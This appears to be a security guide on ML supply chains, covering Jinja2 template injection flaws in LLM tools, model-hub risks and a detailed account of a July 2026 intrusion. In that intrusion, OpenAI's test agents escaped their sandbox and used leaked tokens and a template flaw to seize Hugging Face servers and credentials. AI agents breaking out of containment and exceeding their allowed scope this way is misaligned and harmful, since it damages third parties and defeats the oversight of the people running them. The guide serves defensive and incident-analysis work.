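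5. Refuse files with pointers to outside storage unless the dataset cannot work without them. If it does need them, copy the expected files into the same folder and give the loader access to that folder alone. Open any archive and apply the rules for model files to whatever pickles are inside.
6. Load the dataset for the first time under an account with no credentials. Compare the columns, labels and number of rows in each part with the published description. If the job will use the hub's converted copy of a large dataset, confirm that it is complete.
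7. Read a sample of the rows. Unexpected passwords, settings or system text may mean that a loader has followed a pointer to a private file. In that case, keep the table away from other jobs and replace any credentials it contains.
8. Save the accepted rows as Parquet in a folder that jobs can read but not change. Record the source, the revision, the conversion method and a hash of each file.
9. Point every job at the saved copy, and go through the same checks before accepting a new revision.

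## Handling templates in dataset settings and chat prompts

Templates appear in test questions, chat prompts and some dataset settings. A template engine fills in the blanks and usually also runs any instructions written in the template, so an outsider who can supply a template may be able to execute code.

### Filling in a name

Many Python tools for machine learning use a template engine called Jinja2, which fills in blanks marked by double curly braces. For example, if a program gives Jinja2 the template "Hello, {{ name }}. You have {{ count }} new messages." and the values "Maria" and 3, Jinja2 returns "Hello, Maria. You have 3 new messages."

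A blank can also contain a small calculation. The template could print the name in capitals, drop the second sentence when the count is zero, or add a line for each message. Jinja2 is therefore a small programming language, and a template is a program written in it.

Now suppose Maria types Jinja2 code, braces included, into the box for her name. If the program passes her text to Jinja2 as the value of NAME, Jinja2 copies it into the greeting as ordinary characters. The greeting looks odd, but nothing else happens. If the program instead pastes her text into the template before passing it to Jinja2, Jinja2 cannot distinguish her braces from the programmer's, and it evaluates both. This flaw is called template injection. A program that evaluates an outsider's whole template without restrictions has the same flaw. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* links 462 known vulnerabilities to this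 type of error.

Template injection can lead to code execution because a template can look up the parts of a value and call the functions attached to it. In Python, even a piece of text is an object with links to its type, and from there to much of the running program. An unrestricted template can follow these links to a function that opens files or starts other programs, even though the programmer never gave the template that function.

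### Templates that look like settings

A chat template adds markers that show who wrote each message in a conversation. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, models can expect different formats even when fine-tuned from the same base model, so each chat model comes with its own template. The template is stored in the tokenizer's settings or, in a GGUF file, in the metadata alongside the weights. Someone who downloads a GGUF file probably thinks of it as a set of weights and never sees the template.

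In lm-evaluation-harness, the prompt template is a visible part of the task file. Users of Giskard, an open-source framework for testing AI models, had less reason to expect a template. They could write a rule for the model's answers, and Giskard's ConformityCheck component evaluated the rule as a Jinja2 template. GitLab's *CVE-2026-40320* (2026) warns that developers might not realise this, and that a shared project file could contain a harmful rule.

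Dataset settings can also contain templates. The Python library fsspec, which reads files from many kinds of storage, accepts a reference file that describes a dataset made from pieces of other files. Each entry gives a piece's name and address, and often its starting position and length. fsspec's *References specification* also allows one pattern to replace many entries. Its example looks to a reader like a list of addresses with a little arithmetic, and Jinja2 uses a counter from 0 to 4 to calculate five entries with starting positions from 1,000 to 5,000.

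Hugging Face reports that the AI agents behind the July 2026 intrusion exploited a template injection in a dataset configuration. The security company Elastic identifies the template engine as Jinja2 and cites OpenAI's later statement that its models drove the attack.

### Flaws disclosed since 2024

An early case involved llama-cpp-python, a package for running GGUF models from Python. It evaluated the model file's chat template in Jinja2's ordinary, unrestricted environment. OSV's *CVE-2024-34359*, published on 10 May 2024, records that a crafted model could therefore execute code. Kodem's *CVE-2024-34359* lists versions 0.2.30 through 0.2.71 as affected and 0.2.72 as fixed. The package read the template while loading the model but evaluated it only when building a prompt, so a test that only loaded the file would not have triggered the code.

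Almost two years later, researchers found the same error in SGLang, a program for running language models on servers. CERT/CC disclosed the flaw on 20 April 2026. It affects reranking, which sorts documents by relevance to a query. When a client used this feature, SGLang evaluated the model's chat template without restrictions, so an attacker could take over the server through a GGUF file with a malicious template. By 27 April, when CERT/CC last updated its note, it had received no reply or patch from SGLang's maintainers. Anyone who runs SGLang should check how the installed version evaluates templates before loading an outside model.

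The Hacker News (2026) groups the SGLang flaw with the one in llama-cpp-python and a 2025 flaw in vLLM, but the vLLM flaw did not let a template execute outside code. vLLM let clients send their own chat template with a request. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-61620* explains that a crafted template could loop excessively and use up the server's memory and processor time, which might make the server stop responding. GCVE's *GHSA-6fvq-23cw-5628* gives 0.11.0 as the fixed version. GitLab's *CVE-2025-62426* (2025) describes a second vLLM flaw, in which extra template settings sent by clients could block the server for long periods. An evaluation job that shares a vLLM server with strangers could therefore stall even if every model on the server is harmless.

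Prompt-building libraries have had similar flaws. LangChain, a popular framework for applications based on language models, let templates access the internals of Python objects. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-65106* (2025), this affects applications that accept template strings from outsiders, but not those that accept only values to fill in a template. Banks, a smaller prompt library, used Jinja2 without restrictions until version 2.4.2, according to GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*. Any application that passed a user's text to Banks as a template let that user execute code.

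According to OSV's *CVE-2026-40320* (2026), an attacker exploiting Giskard's rule flaw needed permission to edit a test definition and then had to wait for someone to run the tests. A flaw in a related package, Giskard Agents, may have been easier to exploit. Its chat function evaluated the message itself as a template, according to a March 2026 CIRCL entry. Messages in a test often come from a dataset, and few people would check each row for template code.

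| Published | Software and affected versions | Who could supply the template | Possible result | Fixed in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | llama-cpp-python 0.2.30 to 0.2.71 | The model's author | Code execution | 0.2.72 |
| October 2025 | vLLM from 0.5.1 | A client of the server | Unresponsive server | 0.11.0 |
| November 2025 | LangChain up to 0.3.79, and 1.0.0 to 1.0.6 | Users of some applications | Access to Python internals | 0.3.80 and 1.0.7 |
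| April 2026 | SGLang | The model's author | Code execution | No patch as of 27 April 2026 |
| April 2026 | giskard-checks before 1.0.2b1 | Anyone able to edit a test rule | Code execution | 1.0.2b1 |
| May 2026 | Banks before 2.4.2 | Users of some applications | Code execution | 2.4.2 |

The problem also occurs outside Python and can expose files as well as run code. LangChainGo, a Go version of LangChain, used the Gonja template engine. BeyondMachines' *LangChainGo template injection vulnerability enables arbitrary file access* reports that a chat prompt could make it disclose any file on the server. In JavaScript, the prompt library @prompty/core allowed code execution through the Nunjucks engine. SecureLayer7's *@prompty/core Server-Side Template Injection to Remote Code Execution* gives 0.1.5 as the first stable version with a fix, which reduces template values to plain data and forbids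 function calls in templates.

### Not evaluating outside templates

The most reliable remedy is to treat outside text only as a value. GitHub gives this advice in its documentation for the code analyser CodeQL, and recommends a restricted environment only where a program must build a template from a user's text. Giskard's developers followed the same principle. They removed template evaluation from rules, according to vuln.today's *CVE-2026-40320*. Users can no longer put placeholders in a rule, but most of them probably never used this feature.

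Chat models are harder to handle because they need some template. A team can keep its own reviewed template for each model family and ignore the one in the downloaded file. The team then has to maintain these templates, and a small formatting mistake can lower a model's test score without causing an error message. This work is reasonable for a team that tests a few model families, but a service that accepts any model has to run templates it has not reviewed.

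### A restricted template environment

CERT/CC recommends that SGLang use Jinja2's ImmutableSandboxedEnvironment, a sandbox inside the template engine. When a template tries to read an object's attribute or call a function, the sandbox first checks whether the action is safe. It blocks access to private and internal attributes, and the immutable version also prevents templates from changing lists and dictionaries. Switching to it usually takes little work, and ordinary templates keep working.

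Jinja's *Sandbox* cautions that the sandbox alone "is not a solution for perfect security". A short template can still produce an enormous output, so the program also needs limits on memory and processor time. The sandbox permits most uses of whatever the program passes to the template, so if the program passes in an object with a function for deleting records, the template may be able to delete them.

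The sandbox has also had flaws. NVIDIA's *Security*, part of the documentation for the dataset-generation tool Data Designer, lists four escapes with CVE numbers from 2016, 2019, 2024 and 2025. All four involved Python's text-formatting functions, which suggests that each fix left another way to exploit the same feature. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1475* (2026), a database entry for the 2024 flaw, confirms that it let a template run any Python code. Rapid7's *CVE-2025-27516* describes the same result for the 2025 flaw, which affects Jinja2 versions before 3.1.6. An owner who relies on the sandbox should therefore use version 3.1.6 or later.

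Data Designer adds its own restrictions by default. It converts values to plain data before the template uses them, so the template never receives a complex Python object. It also permits only a small set of text operations, rejects nested loops and limits the template's size. These rules suit a template that puts a customer's name and city into a sentence, but they would reject many chat templates, which often define variables and loop through both messages and tools. NVIDIA offers a looser mode, still based on Jinja2's sandbox, for when the same person or team writes the settings and runs the tool.

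A sandbox can also fail if the program passes the templates it blocks to a less restricted method. ContextForge, a gateway that connects AI agents to tools, had a less restricted fallback for filling in templates. According to SecureLayer7's *mcp-contextforge-gateway Server-Side Template Injection (SSTI) leading to RCE*, the fix had to ensure that templates blocked by the sandbox were not sent to the fallback.

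A sandbox cannot stop a chat template from adding hidden instructions to a prompt, because adding text is the template's normal function. The 2026 paper *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates*, which the AI security company Promptfoo includes in its vulnerability database, is about this kind of attack. A team can guard against it by comparing the template with the original developer's version and reading a sample of the finished prompts, including some from long conversations.

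### A simpler substitution language

Some tools don't need loops or calculations and can replace each name with stored text. fsspec's *Changelog* records that version 2026.6.0 stopped parsing templates in reference files by default. fsspec's source code describes plain replacement as "the safe option" and Jinja2 as much slower. Users can still turn on full templates, which the library evaluates in Jinja2's sandbox.

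The change should affect few people, because kerchunk, a tool that produces these reference files, uses only plain replacement. But under the new setting, fsspec skips, without raising an error, any entries it would have to calculate from a pattern, so a dataset that depends on them will load with pieces missing. Comparing the number of rows or files with the published description would reveal the loss.

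A template language that looks simple may still do more than replace names. LangChain supports a format based on Python's f-strings, in which a placeholder can refer to part of a value, not just the whole. Its developers blocked such references in November 2025, but in April 2026 OSV's *GHSA-926x-3r5x-gfhw* (2026) recorded that some types of prompt template had escaped the check. The safest substitution language accepts only names from a fixed list inside a placeholder.

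### A separate process

NVIDIA notes that code that escapes the template sandbox runs inside the process that evaluated the template. That process may also hold the model, the test answers and a hub token. A program can instead send the template and its values to a small separate process, which returns the finished text. If the separate process has no credentials, network connection or access to private files, escaped code can do much less harm. The main program can also stop the separate process after a few seconds, which ends any endless loop in the template.

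This arrangement takes work to build and maintain, and starting a new process for every prompt would slow a large evaluation. Preparing prompts in batches reduces the delay, but one harmful template could then affect every prompt in its batch. The process can also read all the values it receives, so an evaluation tool should send it the question without the correct answer, unless the template needs both.

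A sensible default is to run chat templates from outside sources in a restricted environment inside a separate process. Plain string replacement is usually enough for dataset settings, and a team can refuse the few datasets that need more.

### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can ask these questions about any tool that accepts templates. Some answers may not be in the documentation, so the reviewer may have to read the source code.

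1. Which fields does the tool evaluate as templates? The answer should cover model files, test rules and dataset settings as well as the obvious prompts.
2. Who can change each of those fields? A template from a colleague may become an outsider's template when the tool starts to accept shared projects or uploads.
3. Does outside text ever become part of a template before the engine evaluates it?
4. Which engine and version does the tool use, and does every call to it use the restricted environment? SGLang's flaw affected one feature of a large program.
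5. What can the template reach? It should receive plain text, numbers and lists, without settings, credentials or objects that can perform actions.
6. What happens when the engine rejects a template? The tool should stop with an error and not try another method.
7. Does the tool limit the time, memory and length of output for each template?
8. Can a client replace the template or its settings in a request? If nobody needs this, the owner should turn it off.
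9. Can the team see the finished prompt and pin the template that produced it? A model's weights can stay the same while a new chat template changes its answers.

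## Deciding how far to trust a model hub

Besides storing files, a hub scans and converts them, displays their contents, runs small applications and issues credentials. Many pipelines depend on these services, including those whose owners choose safe formats and check every author, so a single weakness in a hub can affect many users.

### Services that many users share

Thousands of new models arrive on Hugging Face every day, which Siddiq and colleagues consider too many for manual review. The company relies on automatic scans instead. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, checks the files in public repositories alongside Hugging Face's own scanner. JFrog, another security company, added its scanner in March 2025. VirusTotal (2025), which collects verdicts from many antivirus programs, announced in October that its results would also appear on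 Hugging Face. Digregorio and colleagues describe Hugging Face as the only major hub that integrates scanners.

Most users see the same few labels, so one wrong label misleads all those users. The labels are also mostly advisory. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* (2024) notes that Hugging Face marks a dangerous pickle as "unsafe" but still lets people download it.

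A conversion service opens files from many authors and offers each author a new copy in a safer format. An attacker who controls the converter can change what all those authors publish. Dataset previews depend on the workers described earlier, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face through this kind of data processing in July 2026. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had seen no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or applications.

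Hugging Face Spaces are applications that users write and the company runs on its servers. Each one runs in a container that separates it from the rest of the system. The container protects Hugging Face from the application, but it does not protect visitors who type passwords or private data into the application, so they are trusting its author.

An access token lets a program act as a user without the user's password. Someone who steals a read-only token can copy private models and datasets. If the token also permits writing, the thief can replace files in any repository it covers, and everyone who loads the newest revision will get the replacements.

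### How many uploads are malicious

Published counts of dangerous models range from a few dozen to tens of thousands, mainly because researchers count different things. JFrog and Zhao et al. reported counts in 2024. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) covers the most repositories, and Ali and Case report the newest figures.

| Count by | What it covered | Models counted | What qualified a model | Researchers' tests |
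| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JFrog | Hugging Face, early 2024 | About 100 | A harmful payload, after removing false alarms | Most of them |
| Zhao and colleagues | 705,991 Hugging Face repositories, July 2024 | 91 | Malicious behaviour in the code, confirmed by hand | Some, number not given |
| Protect AI | 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories, April 2025 | 51,700 | Any "unsafe" or "suspicious" finding, whatever the author intended | Not separated |
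| Ali and Case | 145,000 uploads to three hubs, March to May 2026 | 41 | A harmful action while the model ran | Two described as real-world malware |

Protect AI's scanner flags any model able to run code as unsafe, so its total includes many ordinary models in risky formats and is not a count of malware. An earlier scan by the company found 3,354 models able to run code among more than 400,000, or under 1%, compared with 3.7% in 2025. Protect AI added new types of detection between the two scans, so the increase doesn't show that uploads became more dangerous.

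Large totals can also include many false alarms. JFrog (2025) examined the models that Hugging Face marked "unsafe" because of pickle scanning and judged over 96% of them harmless. JFrog sells a competing scanner and benefits from this conclusion, but Qin and colleagues' much smaller sample, described earlier, is consistent with it.

JFrog's own 2024 count also needs careful reading. JFrog reported that the roughly 100 models contained real, harmful payloads, but also that most "malicious" payloads on the hub come from researchers and bug hunters. It told Ars Technica (*Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*, 2024) that ten of the models were "truly malicious", meaning they compromised the user's security when loaded.

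It can be hard to tell a test from an attack. One model that JFrog found opened a connection through which someone elsewhere could control the user's computer. The connection went to an address on a South Korean research network, which suggests a researcher was behind it. JFrog connected a decoy machine with fake credentials to the server, but received no commands before the connection ended a day later. Zhao and colleagues found ten models from another account with similar code. Their pages labeled them "for research use" and warned people not to download them, but the code made working connections to outside servers, so the models were dangerous to load whatever their author intended.

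Of Zhao and colleagues' 91 models, 76 used pickle or a related format and 15 were Keras models with harmful Lambda layers. Almost a fifth of the repositories they covered were empty, and excluding those raises the rate given earlier to about 1 in 6,300.

Ali and Case made all 41 of their finds among the 105,000 uploads they took from Hugging Face, a rate of about 1 in 2,600. They found none in 30,000 uploads to ModelScope or 10,000 to Kaggle. At Hugging Face's rate, the ModelScope sample would have contained about 12, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Ali and Case note that Hugging Face attracts the most attention from attackers and security researchers. Of the two models they call real-world malware, one gave an attacker remote control of the computer. It stayed undetected for three days and had been downloaded 108 times when they found it. The other collected information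 about the machine and sent it out.

These rates count every upload equally, but people don't choose models at random. Most uploads have few users, while an attacker who compromises a popular repository or gets a malicious model near the top of the search results can reach thousands. The weaknesses below therefore matter even though malicious uploads are rare.

### A demonstration against the conversion service

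In February 2024, the security company HiddenLayer showed that a single malicious model could compromise Hugging Face's service for converting PyTorch files to safetensors. HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* explains that anyone could request a conversion of any public repository, including somebody else's.

1. It downloaded the PyTorch file and loaded it without restrictions.
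2. It wrote the weights to a safetensors file and checked that the two files differed in size by no more than 1%.
3. An official account called SFconvertbot proposed adding the new file to the repository.
4. The repository's owner accepted or rejected the proposal.

Malicious code in the PyTorch file ran in the first step, in the same program that carried out the next two, so it could disable the size check and read the bot's token. An attacker with that token could have sent proposals to any repository on the site under the name of an official Hugging Face account.

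HiddenLayer confirmed that its code ran on the live service and could contact an outside server, but the researchers did not take the token. They tested the second part of the attack, altering the converter so that it changed every later user's model, only in their own application, where the alteration survived a page refresh. The evidence is therefore stronger for the first part than for the second. HiddenLayer reported no sign that anyone had used either.

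SFconvertbot had made 42,657 contributions by then, and both Google and Microsoft had accepted some. Owners had little reason to refuse a safer file from an official account. A scanner would not have helped them, because an altered model in safetensors is still just arrays of numbers. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), the safetensors audit described earlier, had listed the underlying flaw, code execution in the conversion script, almost a year before.

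A model's owner can check a proposed format conversion by repeating it on an isolated machine and comparing the arrays, because a change of format alone should leave the stored values the same.

### Abandoned account names

A model's address on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) reports that when an owner deletes an account, anyone else can register its name and then upload a different model at the old address.

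If the original owner deleted the account without transferring the model, programs that use the address fail until someone recreates it, which alerts their users to the problem. Users may get no warning if the owner first transferred the model to another account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so programs keep working after the old account is deleted. Once a stranger registers the old name and recreates the model, the redirect stops and the programs load the stranger's files.

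Saraf and Balassiano, who work for the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that list Hugging Face models in their catalogues. For each service, they found a listed model whose author's account no longer existed, registered the account name, and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to them. The code ran when they deployed the models. On Google's service it reached a dedicated container with limited access, while on Microsoft's it had the permissions of the machine that served the model, which could give an attacker initial access to a customer's account.

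Saraf and Balassiano removed the code afterwards. They had told Google about the problem in February 2025, and Google now checks its catalogue every day and blocks deployment of models whose authors have disappeared. This protects customers of that catalogue but doesn't stop anyone from registering an old name. Saraf and Balassiano also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names a stranger could claim. When they published in September 2025, they still considered the problem unsolved.

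Teams should search their code for model names, including those in default settings and example notebooks. They should also fix any address that redirects, even if it still works. They can replace it with the new address and an exact revision, or use their own copy of the model.

### Access tokens left in public files

Programmers sometimes paste an access token into a program to test it, then publish the program with the token still in it. In December 2023, the company Lasso Security found exposed tokens that gave access to over 600 accounts, including those of organisations such as Google, Meta and Microsoft, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Zhao and colleagues cite Lasso's report, whose title gives the number of tokens as more than 1,500.

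Those figures measure how much access a thief could have had and are not evidence that anyone misused the accounts. But anyone with a write token can publish harmful files from a trusted account. OpenAI's agents also used credentials during the July 2026 intrusion.

Hugging Face scans repositories for exposed secrets. Anyone who finds their token in a public file should revoke it immediately, because deleting the file leaves the token in the repository's history and in any copies others have made. The owner should then check for changes that someone could have made with the token. For a job that only downloads public models, the easiest protection is to give it no token.

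### The false Privacy Filter

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and hides personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). An imitation soon appeared on Hugging Face under the account name Open-OSS. This was the trending repository mentioned earlier, whose program stole browser data and login keys.

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) explains how the attacker deceived people. The attacker copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including its link to a genuine OpenAI document. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and start a program by hand. That program displayed false training results to look like an ordinary loader, then fetched malware that worked only on Windows.

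The repository's 244,000 downloads and 667 likes were also almost certainly inflated, according to HiddenLayer. Of the accounts that liked it, 657 had names in one of two patterns that look automatically generated, such as a first name, a last name and three digits. The number of real victims could therefore be far lower than the download count.

HiddenLayer also found nearly the same malicious program in six repositories from another account. Some of these repositories were named after well-known models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. The account had uploaded them on 24 April, 13 days before HiddenLayer identified the false Privacy Filter on 7 May. Hugging Face removed the false Privacy Filter after HiddenLayer reported it.

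Attackers had impersonated companies on the hub before. *Security concerns rise as Hugging Face hosts malicious AI models*, a news article, describes a model that was falsely presented as the work of the genetics company 23andMe and searched for cloud passwords. It had thousands of downloads before it was removed. Hugging Face says it has verified the profiles of major companies since 2022, but this helps only users who look for the verification badge. It is safer to find a company's model by following the link to the hub from the company's own website.

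### Exact revisions, hashes and signatures

Hugging Face gives each revision of a repository its own identifier, and a program that loads a model by name alone gets the newest revision. To pin a model to fixed files, the program must specify a revision's identifier, because the repository's owner can move a label such as "main" to different files.

Pinning also protects against someone registering an abandoned name. The identifier depends on the contents of the revision, so the new owner cannot attach that identifier to a different model, and the load should fail. Because this failure may be inconvenient, Saraf and Balassiano recommend that teams with important pipelines check the model thoroughly and then keep their own copy.

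A cryptographic hash, the fingerprint mentioned earlier, can be used to check a file wherever it is stored. Nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, the most common kind. A team can calculate the hash when it accepts a model, store it separately from the file, and have each job recalculate and compare it before loading the model. A hash published next to the model is much weaker evidence, because an attacker who controls the repository can replace both.

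A matching hash shows that a model's bytes are the same as before, but not where they came from. A digital signature can show their source. The publisher signs the model's hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, whether their copy came from the hub, a mirror or a colleague's disk. But users have to know whose signature to expect, because an attacker can sign a harmful model with their own key, and software that checks only for a valid signature will accept it.

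The four weaknesses above show where each check helps.

| Weakness | Exact revision or recorded hash | Publisher's signature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compromised conversion service | Keeps the old file until the team accepts the new one | The original author's signature doesn't cover the converted file, and one from the service would still look valid |
| Abandoned account name | Stops the load if the team chose the revision or hash earlier | Detects the change if the team knows the original signer |
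| Stolen access token | Keeps out files uploaded after the team's choice | Detects the change unless the thief can also sign |
| Imitation of a known publisher | No help, because the user starts with the false model | Helps if the user checks the signer's identity |

None of these checks proves that a model is harmless. An honest publisher can sign a file without knowing that it is dangerous, and a pinned revision may have been malicious from the start. The checks also don't reveal whether someone trained the model to misbehave.

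Pinning and hash checks also cover only the files they are applied to. The fake Privacy Filter fetched its commands from a public website, so the attackers could change what it did even for a user who had pinned the revision and checked every hash.

### The state of model signing

Tools for signing models are fairly new. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool that Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer helped develop. It signs a list of hashes of all the files in a model's folder, so verification fails if someone swaps a tokenizer or configuration file, even if the weights are unchanged. Publishers can use their own keys or Sigstore, a public service that links a signature to an identity such as an email address and records it in an open log. Publishers can check the log for signatures that somebody else made in their name.

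NVIDIA began signing the models in its own catalogue in 2025. Hugging Face supports signed commits, in which the person who records a change to a repository signs it. The signature is useful evidence of who made the change, but users have to look for it.

Few models appear to be signed, though there are no good recent figures. Signing is optional on Hugging Face, and the usual loading functions don't require it. Five months after the signing tool's release, Saraf and Balassiano recommended pinning, private copies and searches for reusable names, but didn't mention signatures. A rule that accepted only signed models would therefore exclude most models a typical team wants to use. Such a rule is more practical inside a company, where the team that trains a model can sign it and the team that deploys it knows which signature to expect.

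### Which services to rely on

A hub is a reasonable place to get files, but its labels and rankings are poor reasons to run them. The team should give almost no weight to a new repository's downloads, likes or trending position, because attackers can inflate them. A long history under an account that the publisher links to is better evidence. An attacker with a stolen token could still tamper with that account's files, so the team should check recent changes before choosing a revision.

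If the model matters, it is worth converting on the team's own isolated machine. A converted copy from the hub is more convenient and usually fine for an experiment, but the team has to trust whoever converted it as well as the author. The same applies to models from a cloud provider's catalogue. The team should ask where the provider gets each file and whether it pins the revision, since even a familiar company may list models it didn't make or check.

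A team that runs a model repeatedly should keep its own checked copy, as it would for a dataset. Later jobs then won't depend on the hub's accounts, redirects or converters. They also won't include the author's security fixes, so someone needs to review new revisions from time to time.

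## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing uploaded crafted datasets to Hugging Face and used them to break into its servers. The agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process the hub's datasets, and from there reached private code, credentials and data. The attack relied on weaknesses described in earlier sections, including access tokens in public files and a data format that can refer to files outside itself.

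Both companies have published detailed accounts of the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, reconstructs the attack from logs the company recovered. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, based on its own investigation. OpenAI had reasons to describe its own failure favorably, but the security company CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings, and the two accounts agree on how the agents got in. Times below are in UTC.

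### A test of hacking skill

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find a flaw in software and develop a working attack on it. OpenAI ran the test on its own machines, and the benchmark's maintainers had no part in it. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on sale that month, and an internal research model that it never intended to release.

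OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that normally stop its models from doing high-risk hacking work. This is a reasonable way to measure ability, because a refusal doesn't show whether a model could have done the task. But it left the sandbox, the closed environment in which the agents worked, as the main protection for everyone else. The sandbox had no direct internet connection, and agents could install software only through an internal package service.

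Some of the tasks may be impossible. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of them (22%). OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent and found that its agents rarely gave up. They were more likely to look for a way around a task the harder it was and the longer they spent on it.

OpenAI's agents had used exposed tokens on Hugging Face before July. On 13 May, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file for its task used an exposed token to search the hub for it. On 26 May, agents in another run used exposed tokens to create a repository there. OpenAI has found no evidence that the May activity is connected to the July intrusion.

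### Fourteen tokens in a public dataset

On 8 July, agents reached the public internet through a previously unknown flaw in the package service, a copy of Artifactory that OpenAI ran itself. JFrog, which makes Artifactory, has since fixed the flaw. JFrog also makes a scanner that checks files on Hugging Face.

Agents in several test runs then inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts a million datasets, might have models, datasets or solutions related to their tasks.

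The agents also used other people's systems. In July, OpenAI counted four accounts on four outside services connected to the incident, two of which the agents only read. Hugging Face's timeline gives most attention to an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the internet. The agents took control of it and used it as a base for the attack. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that Hugging Face later amended its post to clarify that Modal's own infrastructure was not compromised.

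On the morning of 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset on the hub. They belonged to ordinary users and all had write access, so the agents could now upload datasets from existing accounts. The tokens made the attack easier but were not its real cause, because Hugging Face's automated workers opened whatever any user uploaded, and a human attacker could have created a new account.

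### Two weaknesses in the dataset loader

The first crafted dataset reached the hub at 04:35 on Saturday 11 July. It contained an HDF5 file with a reference to external storage. Three minutes later a production worker opened the dataset to prepare its preview, followed the reference, and returned the contents of a private file from its own machine through the hub's public interface.

At this point, the agents had only read files on Hugging Face's servers and had not run any of their own code there. The HDF Group's *When an HDF5 file points outside itself* confirms that the HDF5 library was not compromised. The file disclosure was still damaging because the agents obtained the worker's source code and its settings, which included live credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. Agents in other test runs soon repeated the technique.

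That afternoon an agent used a separate HDF5 weakness to make a worker return a small part of its memory, but the agents gained control of the workers by another route. OpenAI's technical report lists the memory read, while Hugging Face's summary of the attack mentions only two ways in.

That route was template injection. The agents supplied an fsspec reference file (described in the section on templates) containing Jinja2 expressions. Hugging Face's loader evaluated them without a sandbox, so an expression in the dataset's settings could start a program on the worker. An agent first established that the flaw would work but did not use it. The first confirmed code execution came soon afterwards, at 16:07.

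The first code execution came about eleven and a half hours after the first file disclosure. According to Hugging Face, both weaknesses were in the same loader, which used settings supplied by the uploader to decide how to read a dataset. An attacker who has just read a worker's source code has a much better chance of finding a second flaw in it. The order of events is consistent with the agents having found the template flaw this way, but neither company has shown that they did.

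### From one worker to several clusters

The agents ran code on more workers that evening. The workers held credentials for other parts of Hugging Face's systems, and the agents used those credentials to move into them. By midnight, the agents had full control of at least one production machine.

Around the same time, the agents gained what OpenAI calls administrator-equivalent access to a cluster, a group of machines that run programs under common management, though OpenAI describes that access as read-only. Early on 12 July, they went further in a second cluster by starting a container that could reach the host machine's files. OpenAI says the agents went from running code in a single worker to having administrative and machine-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

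Over the rest of the weekend the agents collected credentials for Hugging Face's production databases, cloud accounts, private network and staff messaging service, along with dozens of keys for other companies' services. Shortly before 01:00 on Monday 13 July they downloaded four private code repositories.

Later that day the agents changed a private repository and submitted the change as a draft for review. Submitting it made Hugging Face's automatic build system run something for them, but the draft never became part of a release. The last action Hugging Face reconstructed was at 14:14, when the agents had been inside its systems for about two and a half days.

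### What 17,600 actions means

Hugging Face reconstructed 17,613 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters of related steps. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number for each day.

| Day | Actions | Share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 July | 3,779 | 21% |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 6% |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 44% |
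| 12 July | 3,892 | 22% |
| 13 July | 1,130 | 6% |

The total of 17,613 actions is a poor measure of how much harm the agents did, though it gives a fair indication of how much evidence the investigators had to sort through. Most of the actions failed, according to Forlini. More than a quarter came before 11 July, when the first crafted dataset reached a worker, so these were preparation or took place on other companies' systems. The count may also be incomplete, because Hugging Face worked mainly from logs in the hijacked application on Modal and could have missed anything the agents did without going through it.

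The agents ran code on 41 workers, each of which handles datasets from many users. But Hugging Face found that the agents had opened only five customer datasets, which, judging by their names and files, seem connected to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, a similar benchmark. The private material they copied included CyberGym files. The only customer records they read were technical details of searches on the dataset server.

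OpenAI's report lists what individual agents took, such as ten protected rows from a dataset for evaluating models and a small subset of rows from a private dataset. This list is hard to match with Hugging Face's because OpenAI organizes it by incident, while Hugging Face counts datasets. The agents also put some of the private data in public repositories on the hub, where other people could have found it.

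In September, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* analyzed material, including Hugging Face keys, that the agents had left on public websites. Hugging Face confirmed that the material matched its own findings and that it had revoked all the keys in July.

### What Hugging Face found untouched

In its first statement, Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces. It also checked its container images and published software packages and found them clean. In its 27 July timeline, Hugging Face stated more firmly that, apart from the five datasets, the intrusion affected no customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages.

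This is good evidence, but it shows less than it seems to. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that a finding that nobody shipped an unauthorised package does not mean that nobody had the access to ship one. OpenAI's later report supports this point, since it says the agents changed private source code and held user tokens that could write to public repositories. The agents seem to have left the hub's contents alone mainly because changing them did not serve their aim. An attacker with the same access and a different aim might have targeted popular models.

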